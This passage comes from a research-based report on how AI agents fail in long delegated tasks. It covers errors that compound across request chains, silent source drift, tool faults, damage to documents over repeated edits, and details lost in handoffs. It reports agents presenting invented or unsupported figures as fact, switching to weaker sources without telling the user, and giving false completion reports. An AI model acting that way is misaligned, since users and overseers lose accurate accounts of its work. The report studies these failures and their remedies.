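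The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, from 35% to 41% on average. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agent starting the repair in a new conversation, where it first has to work out what the code does. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a test of models on office documents, found a similar trade-off. When an agent could run and repair its own work, 98–99% of its programs ran, compared with 57–62% when a model had to answer in one go, but the repairs sometimes undid work that had been correct.

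More specific information helps more than repetition. When the message named the failing tests, Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its misses in one round. With the bare message, it repaired 17% in one round and 29% after four. Naming the tests also led it to change more code and break something in 12% of rounds, compared with 7% with the bare message.

Real users will sometimes complain about correct work, and a separate experiment on 100 chains included checkers that did the same. The agent kept one conversation throughout and had to get every request right, with one repair allowed. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 chains without a checker and 64 with a perfect one. It still completed 64 when the checker wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten. When the checker rejected every other correct submission, it completed only 53, so frequent false alarms cancelled most of the benefit.

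The message in these experiments came from the hidden tests, so it was available after every failure. People who delegate work usually have no such tests, so the gain of 8 percentage points is best read as what a very attentive user could achieve by saying only that the result is wrong.

### Limits of the experiment

All the projects are in Python and many are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start. The requests in a chain also depend on each other less than the chain's length suggests. The longest series in which each request uses something from an earlier one typically has six requests, so a mistake in request 3 may not affect request 15.

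Language models wrote and checked the requests, and no person has yet reviewed them systematically. This matters because a test may require something that the request does not mention. A model that re-examined doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 new failures, or about one in six, to the test. These labels are uncertain, because in an earlier sample two models agreed on a failure's label only 55% of the time. If the labels are roughly right, the agents' true error rate is somewhat lower than reported.

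Fixed tests can also pass inadequate code, because they don't check whether it is readable or whether the user would want it. In its *Research Update* (2025), the research organisation METR examined agents' work on 18 real programming tasks and found that working code often could not be used as it was, because of poor quality or missing tests. Those agents date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the silent misses in the BOBA chains include only those that the developers' tests could detect.

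The most important limit is probably the lack of memory between requests. A person who gives an agent twenty related requests often does so in one conversation, or at least provides notes. In earlier runs where Cuadron and Gupta kept one conversation, Fable 5 got every request right in 66% of chains, compared with 36% on its first attempts when each request began afresh. For GPT-5.6, the figures were 44% and 33% respectively. Cuadron and Gupta warn that their measures for the two kinds of run are not interchangeable, so this comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that forgetting accounts for a good part of the failures, especially for Fable 5, which often broke its own earlier work.

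Memory does not remove the effect of an earlier mistake. In the experiment behind the table above, the models continued the conversation in which they had made the silent miss and still failed between 22% and 29% of the next requests.

### Does the same happen outside programming?

Other kinds of work rarely come with hidden tests for every step, so the evidence there is thinner. It agrees with the BOBA results mainly in showing that agents seldom recover from mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two sets of tool-use and customer-service tasks. The model made at least one error in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other, and it later recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps. A larger language model labeled the errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) similarly concludes, from three domains, that agents fail on long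 tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often than on short tasks. Its method picks a single decisive step in each failed run, which favors this explanation over one in which several causes combine.

Mistakes like the VAT error may go unnoticed for especially long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed runs back to where the error began. In one collection, invented facts came to light after a median of 5 steps, and misread information after a median of 8.5. Only 10 cases involved misread information, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, though, because a misread number still matches its source.

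A case in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) closely resembles the supplier memo. An agent had to measure the error of a weather model's five-day forecasts. Early on, its program stopped because two tables had different shapes, and the agent corrected only half of the formula. It then divided by 121, the number of latitudes in the data, instead of 240, the number of longitudes. This made every error too large by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41, so the agent reported 37.9 metres instead of 26.9. Because the rival forecast's error grew by the same factor, the weather model's error was still smaller, and the agent found nothing wrong when it reviewed its work.

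The strongest evidence that inherited mistakes may matter less comes from *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), which examines a multi-step procedure for judging reviews of scientific papers. In one branch of the procedure, the final judgements were wrong 47% of the time when the earlier steps were flawed, compared with 31% when they were correct. But the earlier steps were usually correct, so cases with flawed input accounted for only 16% of the errors in that branch and 3% in another.

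The BOBA figures fit this better than the paper's title suggests. About 60% of the new failures occurred in projects with no earlier fault open at the time. If the agents had failed at a rate of 6.6% instead of 15.8% whenever a fault was open, there would have been about 23% fewer new failures. The others would still have happened, though each could then have stayed in the project until the end of the chain.

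## How do an agent's sources change without anyone noticing?

The coding agents in the BOBA chains created most of their own mistakes. The outdated price for supplier A, however, was correct when somebody exported it from the database, and the agent copied it accurately.

Four properties of a source are enough to show what changed: its identity (which document, database or page it is), its version (which state of the content the agent saw), when the agent read it, and its authority (whether it is the right place to settle the question).

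| Property | What the manager intended | What the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The firm's price database | A file exported from that database |
| Version | Current prices | Last quarter's prices |
| Time of reading | Today, from the live database | Today, from a file that somebody made last quarter |
| Authority | The firm's record of what A charges now | A record of what A charged last quarter |

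Old data can look current because an agent read it recently. The log correctly shows that the agent opened the file this morning, but the file holds a price exported from the live database months ago. Which source is better depends on the question, and for a report on what the firm paid last quarter, the export would be better than the live database.

Source drift happens when any of the four properties changes and nobody tells the user. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, similarly defines a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns information that isn't good enough for the task, without anyone adequately disclosing the limitation.

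Drift can arise in at least five ways, and they often overlap. The supplier memo combines a failed source with an outdated copy.

### The content changes at the same address

The content at a web address or in a file can change while the address or file name stays the same. Suppose the price database had worked. The agent reads A's price at nine, a colleague enters a new price at ten, and the agent finishes the memo at eleven. Unless the agent queries the database again and compares the two replies, it has no sign that the price changed. The memo then cites the database for a price that the database no longer shows, and a manager who checks might conclude that the agent made the number up.

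Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper on this gap (not the test on office documents mentioned earlier, which has the same title), points out that an agent normally assumes nothing has changed between two of its steps. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that operate a web browser. The page can change while the model interprets it and chooses an action, so a click may land on something other than what the model saw. Both papers are mainly about attackers who exploit the gap, but a colleague can cause the same problem by updating a price after the agent reads it and before the agent uses it.

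Changing web references are an old problem. A 2016 study reported that three out of four web references in scholarly work led to changed content. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later.

But a page can change and still support the claim that cites it. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) returned in October 2026 to web pages that automated question-answering systems had cited in 2023 for claims that experts checked. In 981 cases, the 2023 passage had supported the claim and the page still loaded properly. A language model judged that the current page no longer supported the claim in 5.8% of these cases. Spread evenly over three years, that is roughly one page in 19,000 per day, so a page like these will rarely stop supporting a claim during a task that takes a few hours. Zhang did not measure prices, stock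 levels or shared documents, which change much faster.

The apparent rate of change was far higher, at 21.9%, when Zhang counted every page that the web server reported as successfully delivered. Most of the difference came from pages that had not really loaded, since 217 of the 274 apparent changes were error pages, bot checks, empty page frames and the like. An agent can also mistake such a page for the source.

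### Another source replaces one that failed

In the supplier memo example, the database query does produce an error when it times out. But the agent then opens the export successfully and continues with that result. The memo shows only "10.00", and the manager won't see the error unless she checks the log.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied what agents do after failures of this kind. They built 30 multi-step tasks that used real files, small databases and a local web server, and made a chosen tool call go wrong in one of nine ways. Four agents attempted the tasks in 2,100 runs with a fault. In every task, an agent could still reach the right answer by choosing a sound fallback. The table shows the results for four of the faults, as a percentage of runs.

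| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact | No answer, or honest report of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Locked database | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Timeouts led to a wrong answer in about one run in seven. Missing data did much more damage, because the agent received a normal-looking result and no error message. In one run, the tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of the correct 48,750. The agent had added up real rows and had no sign that others were missing. Kaynar and colleagues call this fabrication, although the agent didn't invent any data.

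Agents seldom questioned partial or garbled data from a tool. In 91% of runs where a tool returned such data, the agent repeated the call at most once. To test whether the content of the reply affected the answers, Kaynar and colleagues made the same call fail at the same point and varied only the reply. Agents gave a wrong answer in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result and in 16% after a plain statement that the data was unavailable. Wrong answers after missing data rose from 38% to 52% when agents did not reason in writing before each action.

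None of the four agents used a top model, and their overall rates of wrong answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. The rate for missing data may also be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with that fault, it changed nothing, for instance because the reply had only one row to begin with. More importantly, Kaynar and colleagues graded whether the answer was right, not whether the agent mentioned its fallback. Some of the 60% of answers that were correct after a timeout may therefore rest on a replacement that the user never heard about.

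Web servers often report success even when a page lacks the content an agent needs. A server sends a status code with each reply, and 200 means that the request succeeded, but this shows only that the server delivered something. Zhang requested 7,293 pages with a simple program of the kind agents often use, and about 60% came back with status 200. Of those, 20.9% lacked the page's main content. Some were product pages with only the word "Loading" where the products should be. A closer review of a sample, mostly by a second language model, suggests that the true share is somewhat lower than 20.9%. Zhang also requested made-up addresses, and about 13% of the sites that replied reported success.

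*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) gives the example of a reply with status 200 and the text "Service under maintenance", which agents often take as the final answer. Loading each page in a full browser solves part of the problem, but in Zhang's tests it took a median of 19.7 seconds instead of 1.6 and still missed the content of some pages.

Sometimes the agent notices that a page is blocked and then picks a poor substitute. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a simulated web, giving them a link to a page and a question about it. The models succeeded in 89% of tasks on average when the page was available and in 44% when something such as a paywall or a dead link blocked it. To succeed, an agent had to use an acceptable source, mention any difference in version and respect the site's access rules, or correctly report that no such source was available. The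 success rate was only 32% when other versions or similar-looking pages competed with the best source.

The simulation probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because its search engine was built to rank misleading pages first. When Liu and colleagues used recordings of real websites, average success was 63%. They do not separately report how often an agent used another version without mentioning it, which would be the closest match to the supplier memo.

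### Later searches bring in weaker sources

An agent can also move to a weaker source gradually, over a series of searches. If it finds no price on a supplier's own site, it may search for the product name, then for "typical price", and end up with a figure from a forum. Every search succeeds, so no error appears, and in the agent's context an official price list looks much like somebody's recollection of one.

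One way to see such a shift is to compare the agent's first and last searches. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses a measure called query drift, which represents each search as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and then calculates

1 − cos(first search, last search).

The result is 0 if the two searches mean the same thing and grows as their meanings diverge. A high value isn't always bad, since the agent may have learned the correct technical term along the way. The measure covers only the agent's searches, not the quality of the sources it finds.

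Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) examined the sources agents use in *AX is the New AEO*. They had agents answer buyers' questions about 1,056 businesses, such as what a subscription costs, in 37,927 sessions. In one session, the agent took seven steps to answer a question about the software company Twilio from the company's own documentation. When asked the same question about HashiCorp, another software company, the agent failed twice to open the site, then searched the open web seven times.

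Across all businesses, agents built their answers from the company's own pages 78% of the time when the site was easy for agents to read and 56% when it wasn't. For the same business, question and type of agent, answers built only from the company's site were on average 41% more accurate than other answers. Those other answers were also 3.7 times as likely to contain none of the facts the buyer had asked for, so weak sources often led to missing facts rather than false ones.

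Finder and colleagues run the website ranking they used in this study, so they have an interest in showing that readable sites matter. They also took the correct answers from the companies' sites, which favours answers built from those sites. That is reasonable for prices, where the company is the authority, but it would be a poor way to judge answers about the product's quality.

The mix of sources can change even if the pages themselves stay the same. According to figures that Finder and colleagues cite, the share of ChatGPT's citations going to the discussion site Reddit fell by between 86% and 95% within one week in August 2026. Someone who asked the same question before and after that week could have received answers based on quite different sources without being told.

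The links in a fluent answer don't always support its claims. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested three answer engines and found citation accuracy of only 40% to 68%, with frequent misattribution. Newer systems may do better. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) notes that when several agents divide up the research, both facts and citations can also get corrupted as one agent passes compressed material to another.

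### The agent relies on an outdated copy or memory

Agents that keep notes between sessions eventually store several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose memory contains a sentence saying that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one saying that he rides for TotalEnergies. When a user asks which team Sagan rides for now, the memory program looks for the stored sentences closest in meaning to the question. Both match about equally well, because the question contains Sagan's name but neither team's.

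Murshed tested this on 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams and heads of government. The search put an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. The memory held about two versions of each fact, so picking one at random would give roughly the same result.

The agent sees a sentence in the present tense. The memory program stores the date separately and may not pass it on. The program treats the search as successful because it found a sentence about Sagan. The user then reads that Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, with nothing to suggest that the information is years old.

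Sorting the best matches by date put the current version first for 93% of questions, up from 46%. But for 97% of questions, the top five results still included both the current version and an outdated one, and the model may read all five. One of the two models that Murshed tested gave worse answers with the sorted results than with the unsorted ones.

Deleting the old sentence when a new one arrives avoids this, provided the program recognises that both are about the same fact. When every sentence used a person's full name, simple name matching put the current version first for 97% of questions. When later sentences used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 17%. A more tolerant matching method reached 71%. Real notes contain many short forms, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

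An outdated fact can also come from the user. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information makes something the agent remembers outdated. The models often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question. They also struggled to recognize that one change can invalidate related memories. For example, if a user mentions that she has moved to another city, an agent might update her address but still suggest her old dentist.

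The export in the supplier memo is an outdated copy of the same kind. A date in the file name would have given the agent a clue, but a file called "prices_A" looks current no matter how old it is.

### Two systems use the same word differently

An agent can read the current version of the right source at the right time and still get the answer to a different question. Suppose a firm's sales system counts customers as active if they have bought something in the past year, while its billing system counts everyone with an open account. An agent that merges the two lists gets a total that fits neither definition. Both systems return valid data, so no error appears, and the reader sees a single number labelled "active customers". The systems are no longer authoritative sources for that number, because neither one defines what the merged total means.

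Doyle-Spare (2026) uses her own term, "agentic workflow drift", for one form of this, in which an agent merges definitions from different systems. In her hypothetical example, a lending agent takes the meaning of "approved" from three systems and forms a combined definition that no credit committee has authorised. Every system still records that its rules have been followed. *Agentic AI Governance in the Reasoning Layer*, where the example appears, is her response as an independent practitioner to a consultation by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for banks. The Bank for International Settlements hosts the document on its website but didn't write it.

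Researchers have measured a simpler version of the problem, in which an agent uses different terms from those in a single data service's API (application programming interface), through which programs request data. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial people-search service for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With the service's own term, "vp", the search returned 28,417 results. With "vice_president", it returned no results and no error message. When they used "vp" but wrote the range as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no limit on company size.

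They then gave twelve models ordinary requests that involved such terms. One field accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only one as an example. The models chose a wrong term in all 88 attempts. In the 94 sessions that ended with an empty result, the agents tried another term in 12% and never found one that worked. They told the user that no such people existed in 41% of these sessions and invented a figure in 12%. The failures disappeared when the researchers listed the accepted terms in the field's machine-readable description.

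Li and colleagues also describe a failure that is harder to notice, which they call a semantic downgrade: the agent weakens the user's request to fit the options it was given. The documentation for a car-search service listed only the conditions "used" and "new", though the service also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and got back a plausible list of the wrong cars. Software that only compares the agent's requests with the service's replies can't detect this, because doing so requires knowing what the user wanted.

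The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach these services, and they tested only services available there. Independent evidence suggests that the problem is common elsewhere too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs and found that 11 silently ignored or cut short part of at least one plausible but faulty request. Ten of them returned the full, unfiltered count when a filter's name was slightly wrong, and one such count was 691 times too large.

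### When is it right to change the source?

A replacement source can be as good as the original or better. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, an agent whose source is blocked may answer from an identical copy, such as the same published article in a university archive. If it finds only another version, such as an earlier preprint, it may use that but must mention the difference. It may never use a page that merely resembles the original, so if it finds neither an identical copy nor another version, it should give no answer and explain what blocked it.

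Some users would want looser rules. Someone who links to a preprint may prefer the published article with its corrections, even if the preprint is still available. But an auditor trying to understand last year's decision needs the figures people had at the time, including any later corrected. The agent often can't know which the user needs, but it can note which version it used.

If the supplier memo had included such a line, the manager might have accepted the old price if A rarely changes its prices and the committee was meeting in an hour. Otherwise, she could have asked the agent to try again or looked up the price herself. The agent was wrong to make this choice for her without telling her.

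An agent may leave such a line out because the change seems too small to matter. By the agent's figures, A's price would have to rise by 12% before B became cheaper, so the agent could reasonably conclude that last quarter's price was good enough. But the gap is that wide only because the agent misread B's price. Once that mistake is corrected, using the old price for A would reverse the recommendation. An agent can't reliably judge whether a change of source matters if its other figures may be wrong, so it is safer to disclose every change behind a number that the conclusion depends on.

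Clear instructions help to some extent. Liu and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a set of access rules and a checklist for listing every substitute source in its final report and explaining any difference. Its success rate on blocked pages rose from 58% to 71%. The model received both together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Instructions help much less with changes that the agent hasn't noticed. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, wrong answers after a "permission denied" message fell from 15% to 6%, but wrong answers when data was missing went from 38% to 40%.

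Even an agent that knows about a problem may not act on it. Dip and colleagues gave a second model the counts that agents had received from faulty services, along with the results of extra queries that exposed the fault. The second model flagged 82% of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the suspect count in 77% of those flagged runs. In a related test, 70% of answers were wrong when agents got only a plain warning. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined, the share fell to 18%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% across seven models. Agents seem to assume that the user wants a number above all, so a manager who would rather have no price than an old one should say so in the instruction. If the agent can't see the change, something outside it has to check the sources, for instance by comparing their digital fingerprints or limiting how old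 the data may be.

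## What is lost when work is edited or handed on many times?

A source can also change because the agent rewrites it. After an agent edits and saves a file, the next step reads the edited version instead of the original, and after an agent summarises a long document, later steps usually work from the summary. If the agent dropped a line or altered a figure, the new text contains no trace of the change.

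Using the newest version of a source helps avoid outdated copies, but it doesn't help here because the newest version is the damaged one. The file also keeps its name and location, so it still looks like the firm's own record.

The risk depends partly on how the agent edits. A person who corrects one price in a spreadsheet leaves the other cells alone, whereas a language model that returns the whole file must reproduce every cell. Twenty such edits to a 4,000-token document require the model to write about 80,000 tokens, and it can make a mistake in any of them.

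### Edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this loss with pairs of edits that should cancel out. A model follows one instruction, then follows the opposite instruction on the result in a new session. In an example from IBM, the model transposes sheet music up a fourth and then down a fourth. A perfect model would return the original document, so the researchers can measure errors without writing a correct answer for every edit.

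Laban and colleagues at Microsoft named their test DELEGATE-52 after the 52 kinds of document it covers, from recipes and accounting ledgers to crystal structures and textile patterns. It has 310 test cases, each with a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually five to ten pairs of edits. The model also receives related documents that it doesn't need, like those a real work folder might contain.

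One of the documents is a ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second is to merge the files back into one in chronological order. The model sees only the category files when it merges them. If it left out a payment or changed an amount while splitting the ledger, it can't check the files against the original, and the error ends up in the rebuilt ledger.

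A program then compares the contents of the two ledgers. Suppose the original has 200 entries and the rebuilt one has 190, of which 20 contain a wrong amount. If the score were the share of correct entries, it would be 170 / 200 = 85%. Of the 15 points lost, 5 would come from missing entries and 10 from altered ones. The actual scoring rules vary with the type of document and ignore harmless differences. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g doesn't lower it.

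The next pair of edits, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, starts from the rebuilt ledger, including any errors in it. A run has ten pairs, or 20 interactions.

### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows how much of the original content six of them preserved on average, and how many of their runs had at least one severe error. A severe error is a drop of 10 points or more in a single pair of edits.

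| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three best models lost or altered about 25% of the content on average, and all 19 together about 50%.

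Severe errors caused at least 80% of the loss for every model, even though the averages look like a slow decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no severe error in 62% of its runs. In the other 38%, it lost about 50 points per run to severe errors (its average loss from such errors, 19.2 points, divided by the share of runs that had any). Someone who gives Gemini a single document will therefore probably get it back with minor damage, but there is a substantial chance that a large part of it will be wrong.

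Early checks are less informative than they seem. Gemini made a severe error in only 6.5% of runs during the first pair of edits, so a user who checks only that pair will usually find no severe error. Early scores also don't reliably predict how models will rank at the end. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, but GPT-5 ended 16 points behind.

Better models' errors are also harder to see. For GPT-4o and the small GPT-5 Nano, at least 70% of the loss was missing content, which a user might notice because the document gets shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, only 22% to 27% of the loss was missing content, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. Another model may not spot these errors. When Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how well two versions of similar length matched in meaning, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation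 in the actual scores.

The loss per pair of edits shrank during a run, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first pair and 0.6 in the tenth. This is partly because most documents had fewer than ten different pairs of edits, so later pairs were repeats. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 preserved about 87% of the content when it repeated the same pair ten times and 67% when the pairs varied. Twenty interactions without repeats might therefore have done more damage than the main results show.

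Earlier damage sometimes spoils later edits, as it did in the BOBA chains. Among results scoring below 20%, about 8% of the steps were impossible to carry out because earlier errors had removed or garbled something the instruction needed. The scores can't show how often an earlier error causes a later one in less extreme cases.

### What makes the losses larger or smaller

Longer documents lose more of their content. Laban and colleagues made versions of five documents in six sizes and gave them to GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. After 20 interactions, the model had preserved 91% of the content of the shortest versions (about 1,000 tokens) and 60% of the longest (about 10,000). The difference was much smaller after the first pair of edits (97% and 90%), so a quick trial with a long document would underestimate the loss.

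Unneeded documents also do harm. When Laban and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.4's final score in the main experiment rose from 71.5% to 77.8%.

The kind of document matters even more. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work at that level. Models did better on repetitive, structured text than on ordinary prose. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting the ledger, tended to cause more errors than local changes, but this relationship was weak and the researchers examined it for only one model.

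More surprisingly, tools didn't help. In the main experiment, models received the documents as text and wrote out new versions. When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python programs, the models' final scores were about 6 points lower on average than without tools. GPT-5.4's score was 3 points lower.

Tools should prevent some copying errors, because a short program can move ledger entries between files without retyping them, but the models often didn't use them that way. GPT-5.4 relied on code alone for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10%. For the rest, they mostly wrote the files out themselves. Laban and colleagues point out that many of the edits require understanding the text, which a short program can't do. Using tools also made the models process two to five times as much input.

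### Would a better agent avoid the problem?

Several critics have objected to the experiment with tools in *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. In a Hacker News thread of the same title, the user simonw argues that an agent that reads a whole file and writes it back does the same thing as a model without tools, "with an extra step". He says frequent users already know not to pass long texts through a model this way.

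The result may not fully generalise to modern coding agents, which usually have a tool for replacing one passage in a file. The agents tested had no such tool. But they could have made these replacements in Python and often didn't, so part of the problem was the models' choice of method. A dedicated tool might change that choice. It would help most with local corrections and least with tasks such as sorting a ledger by category, where the model has to process every entry.

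Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, blames the amount of text the models had to handle and suggests that agents work on smaller pieces of a document. He says agents can make things better or worse, depending on how good they are. He gives no measurements, and IBM sells software for building such agents. The results on document length do suggest that smaller pieces would help, provided the agent puts them back together correctly.

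In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Laban and colleagues responded to the discussion of their research. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, not a measure of models' overall ability or of whether users get what they want. They add that their simple agent doesn't represent products built for particular kinds of work, and that such products can reduce the losses by checking results and using specialised tools. They don't say by how much, and Microsoft sells such products, so independent measurements would be useful.

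The note reports a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the paper's results for its five best models, and an average loss of less than 1% for Python. It therefore narrows the interpretation of the results but does not withdraw any of them.

The method has other limits. The score measures what survived a pair of edits, not whether the first edit was good. A model that did only half of what the instruction asked could get a high score, because a smaller change is easier to reverse. A language model that reviewed 12,409 steps judged that the models had only partly carried out the instruction in 17% of them. Real users also seldom ask for an edit and then its opposite, and they can often undo an edit by going back to a saved version.

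*ECHO* (2026) tests that simpler remedy. A language model proposes changes to a slide presentation as a list of small operations, and an ordinary program carries them out and saves what each one replaces. After up to 445 operations on each of 11 real presentations, the program restored every file exactly. This protects the original from permanent damage, but it doesn't show whether the edits were right, and someone still has to notice an error before undoing it.

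All the models in DELEGATE-52 date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra probably lose less. Among OpenAI's models, the final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. But a better model can still damage a file by editing it in the wrong way. In *WordInferBench* (2026), some agents edited Word documents by unpacking them and changing the underlying code directly. This can break references between parts of the file even when the change itself is correct. Word may then refuse to open the document, or it may discard the changes without warning, so that the agent reports an edit the user's document doesn't contain.

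### What a brief or summary leaves out

An agent that takes over work from another often receives only a short message. Even if the agent in the supplier memo had recorded both problems in its notes, that information could still have been lost in later handoffs.

| Stage | Text that the next agent receives | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | "A: 10.00 net, from last quarter's export because the database timed out. B: 11.20, tax status unclear." | Nothing important |
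| Summary | "A costs 10.00 net and B costs 11.20." | The age and origin of A's price, and the doubt about B's |
| Message to the agenda agent | "B costs 12% more than A." | The prices themselves |

Each text is a reasonable summary of the one before for a reader who wants only the main point. Dates, doubts and origins are easy to drop because the conclusion is still a complete sentence without them. Here the summary introduces source drift that was not in the notes, although no agent switched sources or tried to hide anything.

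A published summary of the DELEGATE-52 study contains a similar error. According to PulseAugur's *Microsoft benchmark finds top AI models corrupt documents*, which a small Gemini model wrote from a single source, leading models corrupt content "in 25% of interactions". In the study, the best models had lost or altered 25% of the content after 20 interactions. A reader of the summary might wrongly conclude that three edits out of four leave a document intact. The mistake may already have been in the summary's source, but readers can't tell from the summary alone.

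*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests handoffs in a simulated company, using 300 tasks and 11 agents in six departments, such as human resources, IT and customer service. Each agent has its own memory and can use only the systems that belong to its role. If a task needs another department, the agent has to write a request, and the recipient has only the information in the request and what it can look up itself.

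In most of the operational tasks, the user's instruction contains every value the agents need, so if a later agent lacks one, an earlier agent failed to pass it on. Yu and colleagues report that many models could do the work of a single role, but success fell markedly when a task required several handoffs. They name context transfer as one of the main weaknesses. But tasks with more handoffs also have more steps where something else can go wrong, so the fall in success doesn't show how much missing information contributed to it.

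Yu and colleagues also tested whether the recipient notices gaps. Agents for finance, legal matters and procurement decide whether a request complies with written policies. In some cases, the researchers deleted a detail that a rule depends on, so the correct response is to report that it is missing. An agent that approves or rejects the request anyway is guessing, as with the VAT, except that here another agent could have caused the gap.

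Information can be lost even when an agent passes work to the right recipient. *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026), a study of voice assistants that pass questions to other agents, includes cases where the assistant delegated correctly but sent an incomplete question or left out the context. The recipient's summary can also leave out information. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that when a stronger model had a weaker one read records for it, the weaker model's summary often omitted signs of where a record came from.

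Passing on everything would avoid these omissions but could cause other errors. Yu and colleagues warn that too much context can mislead the recipient, and GPT-5.4 did worse in DELEGATE-52 when it received documents it didn't need. A brief can stay short and still keep the details that affect the decision. "A: 10.00 net, last quarter's export; B: 11.20, VAT unclear" is barely longer than the summary in the table, and an agent that receives it knows to check whether A's price is current and whether B's includes VAT.

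## How does a draft come to be treated as finished work?

The agent that assembles the committee's agenda receives only the line "B costs 12% more than A", with no indication that the manager has not yet approved the memo. The agent couldn't learn this by opening the memo either, because nothing in its text marks it as a draft.

### Why polish doesn't make a deliverable

A draft becomes a deliverable when an authorised person accepts it, whatever its quality. Once the manager approves the memo, the committee may rely on it, even though the text hasn't changed. Nobody can therefore tell whether the memo is a deliverable by reading it more closely.

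Suppose the memo gives the correct prices, 9.20 and 9.33, but reaches the agenda before the manager has seen it. It is still a draft, and the missing approval still matters. The manager might have held it back for a reason that isn't in it, for example because B has promised a better offer by Friday. The committee also has no way of knowing that the figures are right. It is relying on a check that has not happened, and would rely on wrong figures just as readily.

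Now suppose the manager reads the memo with the wrong prices, 10.00 and 11.20, misses both errors and approves it for the committee. The memo is a deliverable despite its errors, because the committee was entitled to rely on it and everyone knows who has to correct it. A program that checks figures would stop this memo and let the error-free, unapproved one through, while a rule requiring the manager's signature would do the reverse.

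Polish was probably a better sign that a draft was finished when people wrote everything themselves, because a colleague who had spent a day on the wording had usually looked at the content too. A language model produces a tidy memo with headings on the first attempt, whether or not the figures are right.

A draft can come to be treated as finished work in at least four ways. The agent may report unfinished work as done, or release work that the user asked it only to prepare. Another agent or program may use the draft as input, or a person may forward it without reading it.

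### The agent reports unfinished work as done

In a simple agent, the surrounding program treats the model's final message as the end of the task, whatever state the work is in. The manager reads that the agent has finished the memo and verified all prices, and she may approve the memo based on that message alone. If the message is false, she has approved work that was never done. Even a true message only describes the memo, which remains a draft until she accepts it.

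*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report as one that claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required when the log does not support that conclusion. An agent that admits it failed has reported faithfully.

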